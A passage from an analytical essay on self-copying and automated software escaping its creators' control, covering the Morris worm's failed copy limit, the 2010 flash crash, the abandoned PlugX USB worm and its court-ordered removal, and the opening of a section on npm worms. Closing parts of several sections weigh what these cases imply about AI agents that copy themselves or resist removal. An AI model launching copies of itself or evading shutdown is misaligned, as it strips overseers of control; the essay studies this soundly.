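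Other mistakes made the crowding worse. A copy that lost the draw spent some time guessing passwords before it quit. Any error during the check also made a copy permanent, and errors were more likely on overloaded machines, where the limit was most needed. A further fault often made each copy try to infect another local machine on each pass through its main loop. In 1988 Spafford wrote only that the one-in-seven rule had contributed to the load, but by 1991 he considered it the likely main cause. Nobody seems to have measured how much each fault contributed.

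Spafford guessed that the worm sometimes ignored the answer to its check so that defenders could not stop it with a fake worm that gave the answer and made real copies quit. If so, Morris weakened his own limit on copying because somebody else might have used it as an off switch. The worm had no other mechanism for halting its spread, and it disguised its process and encrypted its text to hinder anyone studying it.

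Morris could not stop the worm either. He telephoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, who at 3.34 the next morning anonymously posted three brief instructions for stopping it. The message took well over 24 hours to get through, because the worm had overloaded the machines and networks meant to carry it. By then other people were removing the worm by hand. Within 12 hours of the worm's discovery, a group at Berkeley had published first steps for halting it, but many sites did not receive them because they had disconnected from the network to protect themselves. Most sites were clean by the evening of 4 November. Monitoring equipment still recorded attempts by surviving copies in early December.

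The usual figure for the number of computers the worm infected is 6,000, but the true number is uncertain. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the figure reportedly came from MIT's estimate that 10% of its own machines had been infected. Somebody then applied that rate to the whole Internet, though MIT may well have had a higher share of vulnerable machines than most sites. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total at 1,000 to 3,000, and Spafford's figure of less than 5% of machines also implies fewer than 3,000.

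The cost is even less certain. The Harvard researcher estimated it at between $100,000 and $10 million. The low end looks too low, since two government laboratories alone estimated losses totaling $172,500. Cornell's investigators rejected a much larger figure of $96 million as grossly exaggerated.

### Conduct, security and the law

Spafford came closest to reading the worm as Shoch and Hupp would have. He thought its most obvious shortcoming was a "lack of understanding about propagation and load". Because the worm's author had included some mechanisms to limit growth, Spafford inferred that he had misjudged the growth rather than been indifferent to it. But this takes up only one paragraph of a long technical analysis, and most of Spafford's conclusions concern other things. He wanted better ways to distribute warnings and fixes, including some that did not depend on the Internet, and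 he wanted computer scientists to stop romanticising people who break into systems. In 1991 he attributed the worm to "a breakdown of ethics as well as lapses in security". He firmly rejected the view that the victims had invited it, comparing this to blaming an arson victim for not building a house of fireproof metal.

Cornell's provost appointed a commission, which treated the worm as a matter of one student's conduct. Meredith (1989), in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible for Computer Worm*, quotes its verdict of "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences". Morris refused to be interviewed, so the commission could only speculate about his motives. Cornell suspended him for at least a year, and Spafford reported that the commission did not want the punishment to ruin his career in computing. The evidence is mixed on how clear the consequences were. A graduate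 student in computer science could have known that worms were hard to control, because one of the profession's main journals had described the runaway at PARC six years earlier. But Spafford's analysis suggests that Morris had thought about limiting the worm's growth and got it wrong.

GAO treated the worm as a management failure. No organisation was responsible for security across the whole Internet, so people did not know whom to tell or whose fix to trust. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting instructions and had no specialist in the affected software to choose between them. GAO also found that fixes for known flaws reached users slowly. One manufacturer said that a single repair could require about 12 different patches. Some sites did not install patches even when they had them. GAO mainly recommended that an interagency group serve as a focal point for Internet security.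 It explained the worm's break-in methods at some length but described the excessive copying only in general terms.

GAO also called the worm a virus, "in deference to popular use", and described it as the first to spread over a network automatically. The PARC worms had done that years before, with permission to run on the machines they used, but GAO's history of computer viruses does not mention them. Spafford's first report says that some of the PARC worms "did 'get away' during the tests". His 1991 report repeats most of the passage but omits those words, which described the closest precedent for what went wrong in 1988.

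In response to the same diagnosis of poor coordination, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT had a centre of five people and more than 100 specialists on call. It was to pass on warnings and fixes and coordinate the response to the next emergency, but it could only make recommendations. The worm may not have been the only cause. GAO dates the founding to mid-November, but Spafford places it after a separate break-in on 29 November, when officials cut the link between two networks and added to the confusion by calling the disconnection a test. GAO also understood that CERT would support all research users of the Internet, whereas Spafford had heard that several networks would need to form their own teams.

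Prosecutors treated the worm as a break-in and used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. GAO doubted how well the Act fitted, partly because it did not define "access" and it was unclear whether slowing a computer down prevented its authorised use. In July 1989 a federal grand jury indicted Morris on one felony count (Markoff, 1989, *Grand Jury Indicts Student For Crippling Nationwide Computer Network*). A jury convicted him the following year, in the first conviction under the Act. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050 (CaseBriefsCo, *State v. Morri*).

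Morris's appeal concerned what the word "intentionally" applied to in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Act punished anyone who intentionally gained unauthorised access to certain computers and thereby caused damage or prevented their use, with losses of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. The court disagreed and, according to Casebriefs' *United States v. Morris*, applied the intent requirement only to the access.

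This made the loss of control almost irrelevant to Morris's guilt. Prosecutors had to show that the worm caused enough loss, but it did not matter whether he had meant to clog the Internet or had miscalculated. There is a good argument that anyone who sends a self-copying program into other people's computers should bear the risk that it will spread further than planned, since that risk is a reason not to send it. The rule does not cover the same mistake when the owners have agreed to run the program, as they had at PARC. Authorisation is a sensible test of guilt, but it does not explain why the copies multiplied.

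Even some people who supported prosecuting Morris came to see the outcome as harsh. Spafford later told Computerwoche in *Where is Robert Morris now* that a misdemeanour charge might have been better and that Morris should be considered for a pardon.

### Pranks, diseases and artificial life

Newspapers mostly wrote about Morris himself. The New York Times revealed his name on its front page, under a headline describing him as the son of a government computer security expert. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank* reported that Cornell's commission considered the program neither a work of genius nor a crime. The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus* quoted the commission's speculation about the "unfocused intellectual meanderings of a hacker". Chicago Tribune columnist Mike Royko used the word "vandals". These few examples are not a proper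 sample of the coverage, but "prank", "hacker" and "vandals" all direct attention to the programmer's character.

The other common way to describe the worm was as a disease. When GAO's report came out, the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses* described a virus that had "infected" the system and relayed GAO's finding that lax security had made things worse. The same text could present the worm as both a disease and a prank. Spafford complained that the president of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, had implied in a column titled "A Hygiene Lesson" that the worm was only a prank.

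Specialists, too, used the language of disease. Mark Eichin and Jon Rochlis of MIT defended the word "virus" with a detailed comparison to biology, in which the infected host was the whole Internet rather than a single computer. Spafford replied that justifying a computing term should not require an advanced degree in biology. In his own first report, however, he worried about the "immune system" of Internet hosts.

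Later historians and anthropologists have examined where this vocabulary came from. The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich, in *Flexible Infections* (2000), argued that writing about computer viruses borrowed from immunology and often carried images of foreign invasion and popular anxieties about AIDS. The media theorist Jussi Parikka, in *Digital Contagions* (2007), treated viruses more as a product of network culture than as an intrusion from outside.

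The comparison with disease could have led to the question of control, because epidemiologists study growth rates using arithmetic much like the one-in-seven calculation. In 1988 and 1989, people seem to have taken from it mainly lessons about hygiene: better passwords, prompt patches, and care about which machines to trust. That is good advice for keeping a worm out, but not much help to someone writing a program that copies itself.

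A few researchers took the biology more literally and saw self-copying programs as a form of artificial life, meaning man-made systems that behave like living things. Similar ideas had appeared earlier. Shoch and Hupp had called their simplest test program the Existential worm, because its "sole purpose in life" was to stay alive. Fred Cohen, who gave computer viruses their first formal definition, had allowed that a virus might pass on a "possibly evolved copy of itself".

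Spafford considered the idea in a separate paper, *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (1994). He compared viruses with a list of properties of living things, such as reproduction, metabolism and the ability to evolve. They came close to qualifying but had significant deficiencies, and he concluded that they were not alive and could not become so without a drastic change in the meaning of "life". He was also uneasy about their origins, since people had created and released many of them unethically.

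For the Morris worm, this verdict seems right. Its copies did not vary in any way that natural selection could have acted on. The closest thing to a mutation in either case was the corrupted copy that Shoch and Hupp suspected at PARC, which crashed every machine it reached. Still, the artificial-life reading had one advantage. It focuses on the population of copies, so it starts with how fast they multiply and what keeps them going, regardless of who wrote them or why.

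### Reading the worm as a control problem

Treating the worm as a security failure explained much of what happened. The worm got in through fixable flaws, and a lack of coordination slowed the recovery. But classifying an event sensibly does not ensure that anyone acts on the lesson. When Welchia reached the Navy in 2003, officials there again regretted not having installed an available patch sooner, and Spafford's retrospective is titled *A Failure to Learn from the Past*.

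Those who saw the worm as a crime were right that someone had chosen to release it and had no right to be on those computers. But the PARC case shows that bad ethics cannot be the whole explanation. Shoch and Hupp had permission, took precautions and meant no harm, and they still lost control of their worm. Both worms had a way to limit their numbers, which failed under conditions their creators had not foreseen. The main difference was that one packet stopped the PARC worm, while removing the Morris worm took people across the country days of work. The comparison is rough, because PARC was one building with cooperative users, and the Internet had thousands of machines with many different owners.

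The PARC incident is arguably better evidence than the Morris worm for the hypothesis that people lose control of software that copies itself, because the PARC researchers were careful. It is also harder to find in the records, since there was no crime for the police to investigate and no intruder for a security team to report. Neither event is evidence about whether an intelligent system would pursue goals of its own, although researchers later named a laboratory AI worm after Morris's.

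A defender of the security reading could reply, with good reason, that Shoch and Hupp's remedies help only authors who want to be able to stop their programs. Anyone who sees an off switch as a weakness will leave it out, and if Spafford guessed correctly, the one-in-seven rule was meant to defeat an off switch. Against such an author, patches and prosecution are still the main remedies. The lessons about control are for people who release self-copying software with good intentions, as Welchia's author may have done, or who build AI agents that can launch copies of themselves. They would want to know that a limit on copying can fail under load, and that a warning sent over the network may not arrive if the program has already clogged it.

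There was little official research that might have developed those lessons. In June 1989 GAO reported that DARPA and the two main federal computer security bodies all sponsored or conducted research in the field, but that none of it specifically addressed viruses, a term GAO also used for worms.

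## The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, trading programs disrupted the American stock market much as the Morris worm's multiplying copies had overloaded computers, although the trading programs never copied themselves. Nearly $1 trillion in market value vanished within minutes, and most of it came back within half an hour. Regulators attributed this "flash crash" to a fault in how the market worked. Five years later, prosecutors charged a trader in London, and part of the press retold the crash as one man's fraud. The AI Incident Database lists the crash as an AI incident.

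### Nine per cent of the volume

By 2:42 p.m. in New York on the day of the crash, the Dow Jones index was down more than 300 points on worries about Greek debt, according to Wikipedia's *2010 Flash Crash*. Ten minutes earlier, a mutual fund company had begun to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. An E-mini is a contract, traded electronically in Chicago, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. Reuters later identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to Fortune (2015).

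The selling was done by a program designed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to a joint staff report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*. On an ordinary day this is a reasonable way to sell a lot without overwhelming the buyers, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of them.

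High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts, but they do not hold on to what they buy. Kirilenko and colleagues searched the trading records of more than 15,000 accounts for those that bought and sold all day while holding very little, and classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. Those 16 together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the less active accounts of the same kind together never held more than 1,500. The fund wanted to sell at least twelve times as many contracts as both groups combined ever held.

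Once the fast programs had bought as much as they would hold, they had to sell, and often they sold to each other. The joint report found that in the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, the programs traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. They were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves, but the fund's program counted every trade as volume and sold more in response.

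The program's selling feeds on itself. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands five times in the next minute. Those five trades lead the program to sell another 0.45 of a contract (9% of five), which leads to another 0.2, and so on, until it has sold about 1.8 contracts for each one it would have sold otherwise. Above about 11 trades per contract, each sale leads to more than one further sale, and the selling grows every minute. A worm can grow in much the same way, but the fund's program would have stopped after selling 75,000 contracts.

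By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The E-mini lost nearly 5% of its value in the last three and a half minutes of the fall, and shortly before the bottom the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. At 2:45:28 there were buyers for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day, while the program still had about 40,000 to sell. A safeguard in the exchange's software then halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, and by 3:08 it was nearly back where it had been.

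Individual shares behaved even more strangely, some of them after the E-mini had started to recover. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, give the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple shares briefly traded at almost $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

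The crash did not require a program to malfunction. The fund's program followed its rule, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders bought and sold in the same pattern during the fall as on the three days before it.

### A fault in the market, then a fraud

When the joint report came out, CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) emphasized the software. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" and listed bad economic news from Europe, a shortage of buyers and the large automated sale.

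By then regulators were already working on a remedy. In testimony that May, while the causes were still being investigated, the chair of the SEC described plans to pause trading in any single stock whose price moved too far. These circuit breakers did for single stocks roughly what the five-second halt had done for the E-mini, and they work even when no one knows who is selling or why. They were not a complete fix, since on 24 August 2015 the prices of many exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) diverged from the value of what the funds owned.

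The halt may not have been what ended the fall in 2010. Aldrich and colleagues found that, from about the time the crash began, public reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to mark these trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Perhaps traders had stopped buying because they could not trust the prices they saw. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the delays may just have been a symptom of frantic trading.

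In April 2015 the US Justice Department charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. According to Reuters' *UK speed trader arrested over role in 2010 'flash crash'* (2015), this was the first time the authorities had blamed manipulation for the crash. They accused Sarao of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. He had modified commercial trading software so it could place and cancel orders rapidly. Just before the crash he had about $200 million of sell orders in the market, which he replaced or modified 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC considered him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance between sell and buy orders.

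The AI Incident Database has collected 30 reports on the crash, 16 of them from 2015. Headlines differed on how much the trader was to blame. *The Hindu* explained "How an Indian-origin trader caused the 2010 'flash crash'", the *New York Times* wrote of manipulation that "contributed" to it, and *USA Today* reported that Wall Street was sceptical. The older explanation, which involved a rule about trading volume, did not disappear, but it made a less appealing story than a man trading from a suburban house.

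Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2016). He admitted making at least $12.8 million from the scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The original 22 counts had carried a maximum of 380 years in prison. A judge in Chicago sentenced him to one year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government identify other market cheats. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) states only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

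### How much of the fall was Sarao's

The Trusted Professional, a newsletter for accountants, relayed a 2015 Bloomberg report that Sarao was responsible for 20% of sell orders during the crash. The figure is his share of the orders, not the share of the fall in prices that he caused. Most of his orders were well away from the current price, so they were unlikely to lead to a trade.

Aldrich and colleagues tested whether orders like these move prices, using a record of every change to the list of outstanding orders, timed to the millisecond. They found a build-up of sell orders far from the current price in the hour before the crash, which is consistent with spoofing. But on the days they sampled, such imbalances had little or no relationship with later prices, and the effects they could detect were "minuscule". They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao, because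 they thought the unsettled market and the fund's way of selling were enough to explain it. They added that even if Sarao did set it off, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

The government's expert, the finance professor Terry Hendershott, suggested that imbalances linked to Sarao's account might have been partly responsible for the crash. Aldrich and colleagues cannot rule that out, because nobody can rerun the day and outsiders do not have the code of the programs that were trading. If some of those programs watched for orders far from the current price and helped drive other traders out of the market, Sarao's orders could have mattered.

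His admissions do not settle the question either, because he could speak to his own intentions but was no better placed than anyone else to know what had moved the market. In CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16*|CFTC settlement he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. He also admitted the allegations in the agency's complaint, which according to Nautilus included the claim that he had "directly contributed" to the crash.

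Aldrich and colleagues point out that if a trader as small as Sarao could have caused the crash, the market was alarmingly fragile, which weakens the contrast between fraud and faulty markets. A journalist quoted on Wikipedia compared blaming him to blaming lightning for starting a fire. If the fund's order was enough to cause the crash, a market without spoofers could have crashed in the same way. Prosecuting spoofers is still worthwhile because they cheat other traders.

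### Incident 28

The AI Incident Database gives a trading algorithm's "flash crash" as one of three examples from its initial set of reports, along with a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a wrongful arrest based on facial recognition. Its record of the crash was still on the site in 2026, dated 8 May 2010, two days after the event.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 28* lists three separate parties, Sarao, Waddell & Reed and Barclays Capital, as having allegedly "developed and deployed an AI system". Forbes, in a report stored by the database, mentioned Barclays because one of its trading algorithms seemed to have affected trading that day. The incident's longer description, written for the classification scheme of Georgetown's CSET, is mostly about Sarao. It describes him as placing orders to buy stocks and drive prices up, but prosecutors accused him of placing orders to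 sell futures. It lists the techniques involved as "stock market algorithm, machine learning", although the fund's 9% rule involved no learning and the accounts of Sarao's software mention none. It also still describes him as facing 22 charges.

The labels describe the crash as different kinds of event. The AI Incident Database's *Incidente 28*, a Spanish version of the record, lists "Fraud" as the law implicated. A machine classifier using MIT's scheme marks the cause as human and intentional, but files the crash under a lack of capability or robustness in the AI. A researcher looking for deliberate misuse and one looking for unreliable systems could therefore both count it.

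Whether the database's 2026 rules would admit the crash depends on which program an editor has in mind.

| Program | What it did | Capability that might count as AI | Would the crash probably have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's selling program | Sold 9% of the previous minute's volume | None | No, though a person selling as heedlessly might have had the same effect |
| High-frequency trading programs | Bought and resold within moments | Possibly prediction | Not in the same way |
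| Sarao's modified software | Placed and cancelled orders | None that is known | Yes, if Aldrich and colleagues are right |

Only the high-frequency programs could plausibly have been predicting prices, and the record does not identify the firms that ran them. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, on the three days before the crash, prices tended to rise in the second after these traders had been buying and stayed higher for the next 20 seconds. That could be prediction, or the programs may have reacted to the same signal faster than everyone else. Atherton and McGregor ask for a source that clearly supports the mechanism described, and public sources on these programs do not clearly support either explanation.

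Harm would be easier to establish, because the rules count financial loss and anyone who sold Accenture shares for a cent lost money unless the exchange later cancelled the trade. An editor applying the 2026 rules should probably reject the record as written. A new version centred on the high-frequency traders would be a borderline case.

*AI-Driven Trading Linked to Market Crashes and Volatility on Wall Street* (2023), an entry in the OECD's automated monitor, is based on coverage from the year after ChatGPT appeared. Its machine-written summary includes "early computer programs" among AI-powered trading algorithms and says they contributed to the crashes of 1987 and 2010. By that standard, almost any automated trading would count as AI.

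### The crash as an argument about AI

Writers on AI risk do cite the crash. The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold it in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about machines more capable than people, and drew two main lessons. The first is that simple programs can produce complicated and unexpected effects when they interact. The second is that a program will keep following an instruction after the assumption behind it has failed, even if competent people gave the instruction and the assumption is normally sound. In this case, the assumption was that a high volume of trading means plenty of buyers. Bostrom also observed that automation helped end the crash, because the exchange's system automatically halted trading.

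Goehmann (2025), in *AI and the stock market*, an article for the London School of Economics, uses the crash as a warning that small data errors can have outsized consequences when algorithms do most of the trading. The crash is a weaker example of this than the article suggests, because the joint report's explanation does not depend on a data error, and the late price reports that Aldrich and colleagues found may have been a result of the crash.

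Bostrom's lesson about interaction is the better supported of the two, and it holds whether or not the programs count as AI. Testing each of the 2010 programs separately might not have revealed the problem, because the loop needed both the fund's rule and traders who passed contracts around quickly. The lesson applies for the same reason to AI agents that trade with one another or otherwise respond to each other's actions.

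The lesson about instructions is closer to the problem of alignment, but it has the same limit as the evidence from Welchia. The fund presumably did not want to sell into a market with almost no buyers, and its program had no way to infer that. The lesson holds even if Sarao's orders started the fall, because the fund's program would still have responded to the rising volume by selling more.

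## The PlugX worm, which kept spreading after its operators left

A version of the PlugX malware that hackers released in 2020 had no built-in end point, unlike the fund's selling program in the flash crash. It copied itself between computers on USB drives, and it kept spreading after its operators abandoned the server they used to control it. It contained no AI, and it is one of the clearest examples of how long software can keep going with nobody in charge.

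### A spying tool that travels by flash drive

PlugX is a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control an infected computer from elsewhere. It dates from 2008 or earlier. The Hacker News (2024) reported that several hacking groups shared it, most of them attributed to front companies for China's Ministry of State Security. In 2020 a group called Mustang Panda added the ability to spread by flash drive, probably to reach networks that their owners keep off the internet for security.

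In *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, a report for the security firm Sophos, Szappanos describes how the worm infects a computer. An infected USB drive seems to contain only another drive, which is really a shortcut. Clicking it starts a genuine program made by the antivirus company Avast. The program then loads a malicious code library that the hackers have put in the same folder. To avoid suspicion, the malware opens a window showing the user's files, then copies itself onto the computer. It checks every 30 seconds for another USB drive to infect, according to SecurityWeek. It also collects Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and hides encrypted copies of them on the drive.

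PlugX is a worm only in a loose sense, because someone has to carry the drive and click the shortcut. People do this without knowing that they are helping it spread. The server can order an infected computer to upload or delete files, but PlugX needs no operator to copy itself from drive to drive.

Szappanos traced this variant to Papua New Guinea in August 2022 and then, in January 2023, to Ghana, 10,000 miles away. Further outbreaks followed in Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. All the copies connected to a single internet address written into their code.

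### What Sekoia counted

On 21 September 2023, Félix Aimé and Charles Meslay of the French security firm Sekoia checked that address and got no reply. Sekoia acquired it for $7 and set up a simple web server there. The firm had expected a few thousand victims, according to its comments in The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) reported that the server received about 1,000 requests per second. Over six months, more than 2.5 million different internet addresses contacted it, with 90,000 to 100,000 doing so each day.

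Both figures are Sekoia's counts of IP addresses, not computers, because the worm does not give each infected computer an identifying number. Several computers in an office may share one address, while a home computer may get a new one every few days. The counts also omit infected computers that never go online.

SecurityWeek also reported that the worm was still spreading at an average of 20,000 infections a day. If those were all newly infected machines and the daily total stayed near 100,000, about 20,000 machines would have had to drop out every day, so the average infection would have lasted only five days. That is hard to believe, since the malware's victims are typically unaware of it. Many of the 20,000 were more likely old infections with new addresses. The daily total is therefore probably the better guide to the worm's size, and Aimé and Meslay called it "essentially a small botnet",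 meaning a network of infected computers that take orders from a server.

Nobody outside Mustang Panda knows why the operators left. Sekoia guesses that the worm spread so uncontrollably that the server could no longer manage all the infected machines. If so, the operators lost control much as Morris did, because the copying worked too well. They may instead have stopped paying for a server they no longer needed.

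The operators may not have given up on PlugX itself. Recorded Future's *Chinese State-Sponsored RedDelta Targeted Taiwan, Mongolia, and Southeast Asia* (2025) describes a Chinese group using a customised version until December 2024, and Dream's *PlugX Diplomacy* reports another in files dated December 2025. Aimé and Meslay knew of three more control servers for the USB variants but could not tell whether anyone still ran them. The absence of an operator is well established for only one address and the copies that took commands from it.

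### Two ways to remove it

PlugX's operators had included a command that made the malware delete its files and itself, and Sekoia worked out how to send it. A single reply from the server was enough, and the same reply worked on every infected computer. But the command left the flash drives infected, so a user could reinfect the computer the next day by plugging one in and clicking the shortcut.

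Sekoia's second method used six replies to deliver a small program that cleaned both the computer and any infected drive plugged in at the time. It was much more intrusive because it deleted the hidden copies of documents and moved the user's files back to where they belonged. Neither method could reach a computer that was never online or a drive that was not plugged in. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the way the worm spread made it "nearly unstoppable".

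The legal problem was at least as serious. Sekoia owned the address but not the computers that connected to it, so cleaning them without permission would have been open to the same objection as Welchia. The firm left the decision to the authorities in each country. Because a computer in one country may connect through another, by satellite for example, Sekoia asked each government to list the networks it was willing to have cleaned. Sekoia would then send the command or the cleaning program to any infected machine that connected from a listed network.

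French judicial authorities began the clean-up on 18 July 2024, shortly before the Paris Olympics. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data about infections on their networks, 22 showed interest in removing them, and 10 went ahead, mostly with the simpler method. Sekoia's server sent 59,475 cleaning messages to 5,539 addresses. That is nearly 11 messages per address, perhaps because many computers shared an address or because infected drives kept bringing the worm back.

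The 5,539 addresses were about 6% of the number Sekoia had been seeing in a single day. Sekoia was not surprised, since the countries that asked for disinfection were not the most infected ones, and some of them listed only a few networks. So most of the computers still contacting the server were not disinfected because no authority had told Sekoia to do it, although it could have sent each one the delete command in a single reply.

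### How the FBI got permission

In the United States, a court gave the permission. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, which an FBI agent swore in December 2024, sets out the legal basis. Rule 41 of the federal rules of criminal procedure lets a judge authorise remote searches of computers in many places at once. The investigation must concern damage to computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law that prosecutors used against Morris, and the damaged computers must be in at least five judicial districts. The affidavit describes the malware as evidence of a crime and a means of committing it, so the FBI could seize it, which it did by sending a command that made the malware delete itself.

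The FBI first tested the delete command and confirmed that it did not affect legitimate files. Agents then worked with the French police, who had access to the server. When an infected computer in the United States connected, the server requested its internet address and sent the command. The owners learned of the deletion afterwards from their internet providers.

The first of nine warrants dates from August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. When the Justice Department announced the operation that month, it put the total at about 4,258 computers and networks. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but a computer's address can change, so we can't compare the two figures to work out what share of infected computers the operation missed. It is unclear whether Sekoia's 5,539 includes the American total.

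The affidavit also states that the FBI had been removing infections at "a consistent rate" since August and that many American computers were still infected. If a fixed set of machines had been contacting the server regularly, most should have received the command in the first few weeks, and the rate should then have fallen. The steady rate suggests that more infected computers kept connecting, either because they had been offline or because someone had plugged in an infected drive.

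The FBI had removed malware this way before. In April 2021 it sought a warrant under the same rule to uninstall hackers' tools from Microsoft Exchange mail servers, according to the Justice Department (2021). Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023) describes the court-ordered deletion of the Qakbot malware two years later. In each case the machines' owners had not asked for help. The safeguards were a judge's review, a narrow command and notice to the owners. Welchia's author had provided none of these. The FBI's command also could not copy itself, so it went only to computers that had already contacted the server.

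A Rule 41 warrant requires a crime, so the FBI might have struggled to get one for a runaway experiment like the one at PARC, even if the program was as hard to stop as PlugX.

### Espionage, botnet or success story

American officials presented PlugX as an attack by a foreign state. The Justice Department's headline was about malware "used by China-backed hackers", and the US attorney in Philadelphia said the long infection proved their "recklessness and aggressiveness". The announcement came no closer than the word "recklessness" to saying that the hackers had released something they could not manage, and it did not mention that they had abandoned the server.

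The affidavit could leave a reader believing that the hackers were still in control. It cites probable cause to believe that Mustang Panda "is" deploying this variant, although Sekoia had found the server's address unused fifteen months earlier. It also includes a request for secrecy, in case publicity gave the hackers a chance to alter the malware. That would have been difficult without the server, and the French had already announced their own clean-up five months before the affidavit.

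The chief prosecutor in Paris presented the operation as part of the fight against cybercrime on the eve of the Olympics. NDTV said PlugX, a "cyber-espionage programme", had struck millions of users, although Sekoia had counted addresses rather than people. Infosecurity Magazine emphasised a "groundbreaking" disinfection campaign. *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account that credited the FBI with managing to "finally kill this pesky bit of malicious software", although the FBI had told the court in December that many infections remained.

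SecurityWeek came closest to describing a loss of control, reporting that the botnet was still active although its operators no longer controlled it. These are only a few examples of the coverage, but they suggest that anyone who read the trade press could have learned this and that officials made little use of it. The espionage label accurately describes why PlugX exists but does not explain why it was still infecting flash drives when nobody was collecting the stolen documents.

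PlugX would not qualify for the AI Incident Database under its 2026 rules, for the same reason that the imaginary fixed-rule worm would not. An editor might also struggle to name a specific event, because the most instructive thing about PlugX is that it kept spreading for years.

### Other worms with absent owners

Conficker, a worm from 2008, lasted longer than PlugX. Purdue cyberTAP, a university cybersecurity programme, says it infected millions of computers at first and was still on about 500,000 in 2019. One of the people behind it received a four-year sentence, and the worm kept spreading while he was in prison and after he got out. It is a less clear case than PlugX of a worm spreading without its operators, because its creators released new variants to stay ahead of the police, which partly explains why it lasted so long.

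Retadup, another worm that spreads by USB drive, shows that an abandoned worm can be revived. French police disrupted it in 2019, and 850,000 computers were cleaned, according to Antipov's *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили* (2026). *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports findings by the security company Kaspersky that someone began re-registering the internet domains once used to control the worm around 2024, and used them to install new malware on infected machines. Kaspersky blocked infections on about 15,000 systems. It does not know whether the new operator is the worm's author.

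PlugX's encryption key had two parts. Sekoia could read one in the malware, and the other came from the server, which Sekoia now owned. The malware could not check who was sending it commands. If it had required a digital signature on each command, Sekoia could have counted the infected machines but not cleaned them. Without that requirement, the French police could use the off switch, but a criminal with $7 could just as easily have sent those machines other commands.

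### Does it matter for AI?

PlugX is good evidence that a program can outlast its operators without any intelligence. It needed only a way to copy itself without the server, computer owners who did not notice it, and flash drives on which it could lie dormant. It is more useful as evidence about how to stop such a program. Outsiders were able to stop it partly because it took commands from whoever held a fixed address, and that address had come up for sale.

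A sceptic can fairly object that PlugX is no evidence about whether an AI system would resist removal. The worm deleted itself when someone other than its operators sent the command, and it did not move to a new address or hide a spare copy from the FBI. Whether an AI system would do such things is a question about misaligned goals as well as lost control.

One reply is that if police forces in ten countries could not get rid of a program that put up no resistance, a program that did resist should be even harder to remove. This is partly right, but it assumes that the two programs are otherwise alike. PlugX is small enough to survive on a forgotten flash drive and needs almost nothing from the computer it runs on. An AI agent needs a language model, and a company that hosts the model can cut the agent off without permission from the owner of every infected machine. The argument works better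 for an agent that runs on an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Even then, the agent would need a computer that could run the model, and most of the machines PlugX infected probably could not.

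## The npm package worms of 2025 and 2026

Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, spreads through npm packages that programmers routinely install, whereas PlugX needed people to carry flash drives between computers. Both worms follow fixed rules. Three weeks before Shai-Hulud appeared, attackers had used npm to distribute malware that called on AI but did not copy itself. The AI Incident Database has a record of that earlier attack but apparently none of the worm.

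### One token, many packages

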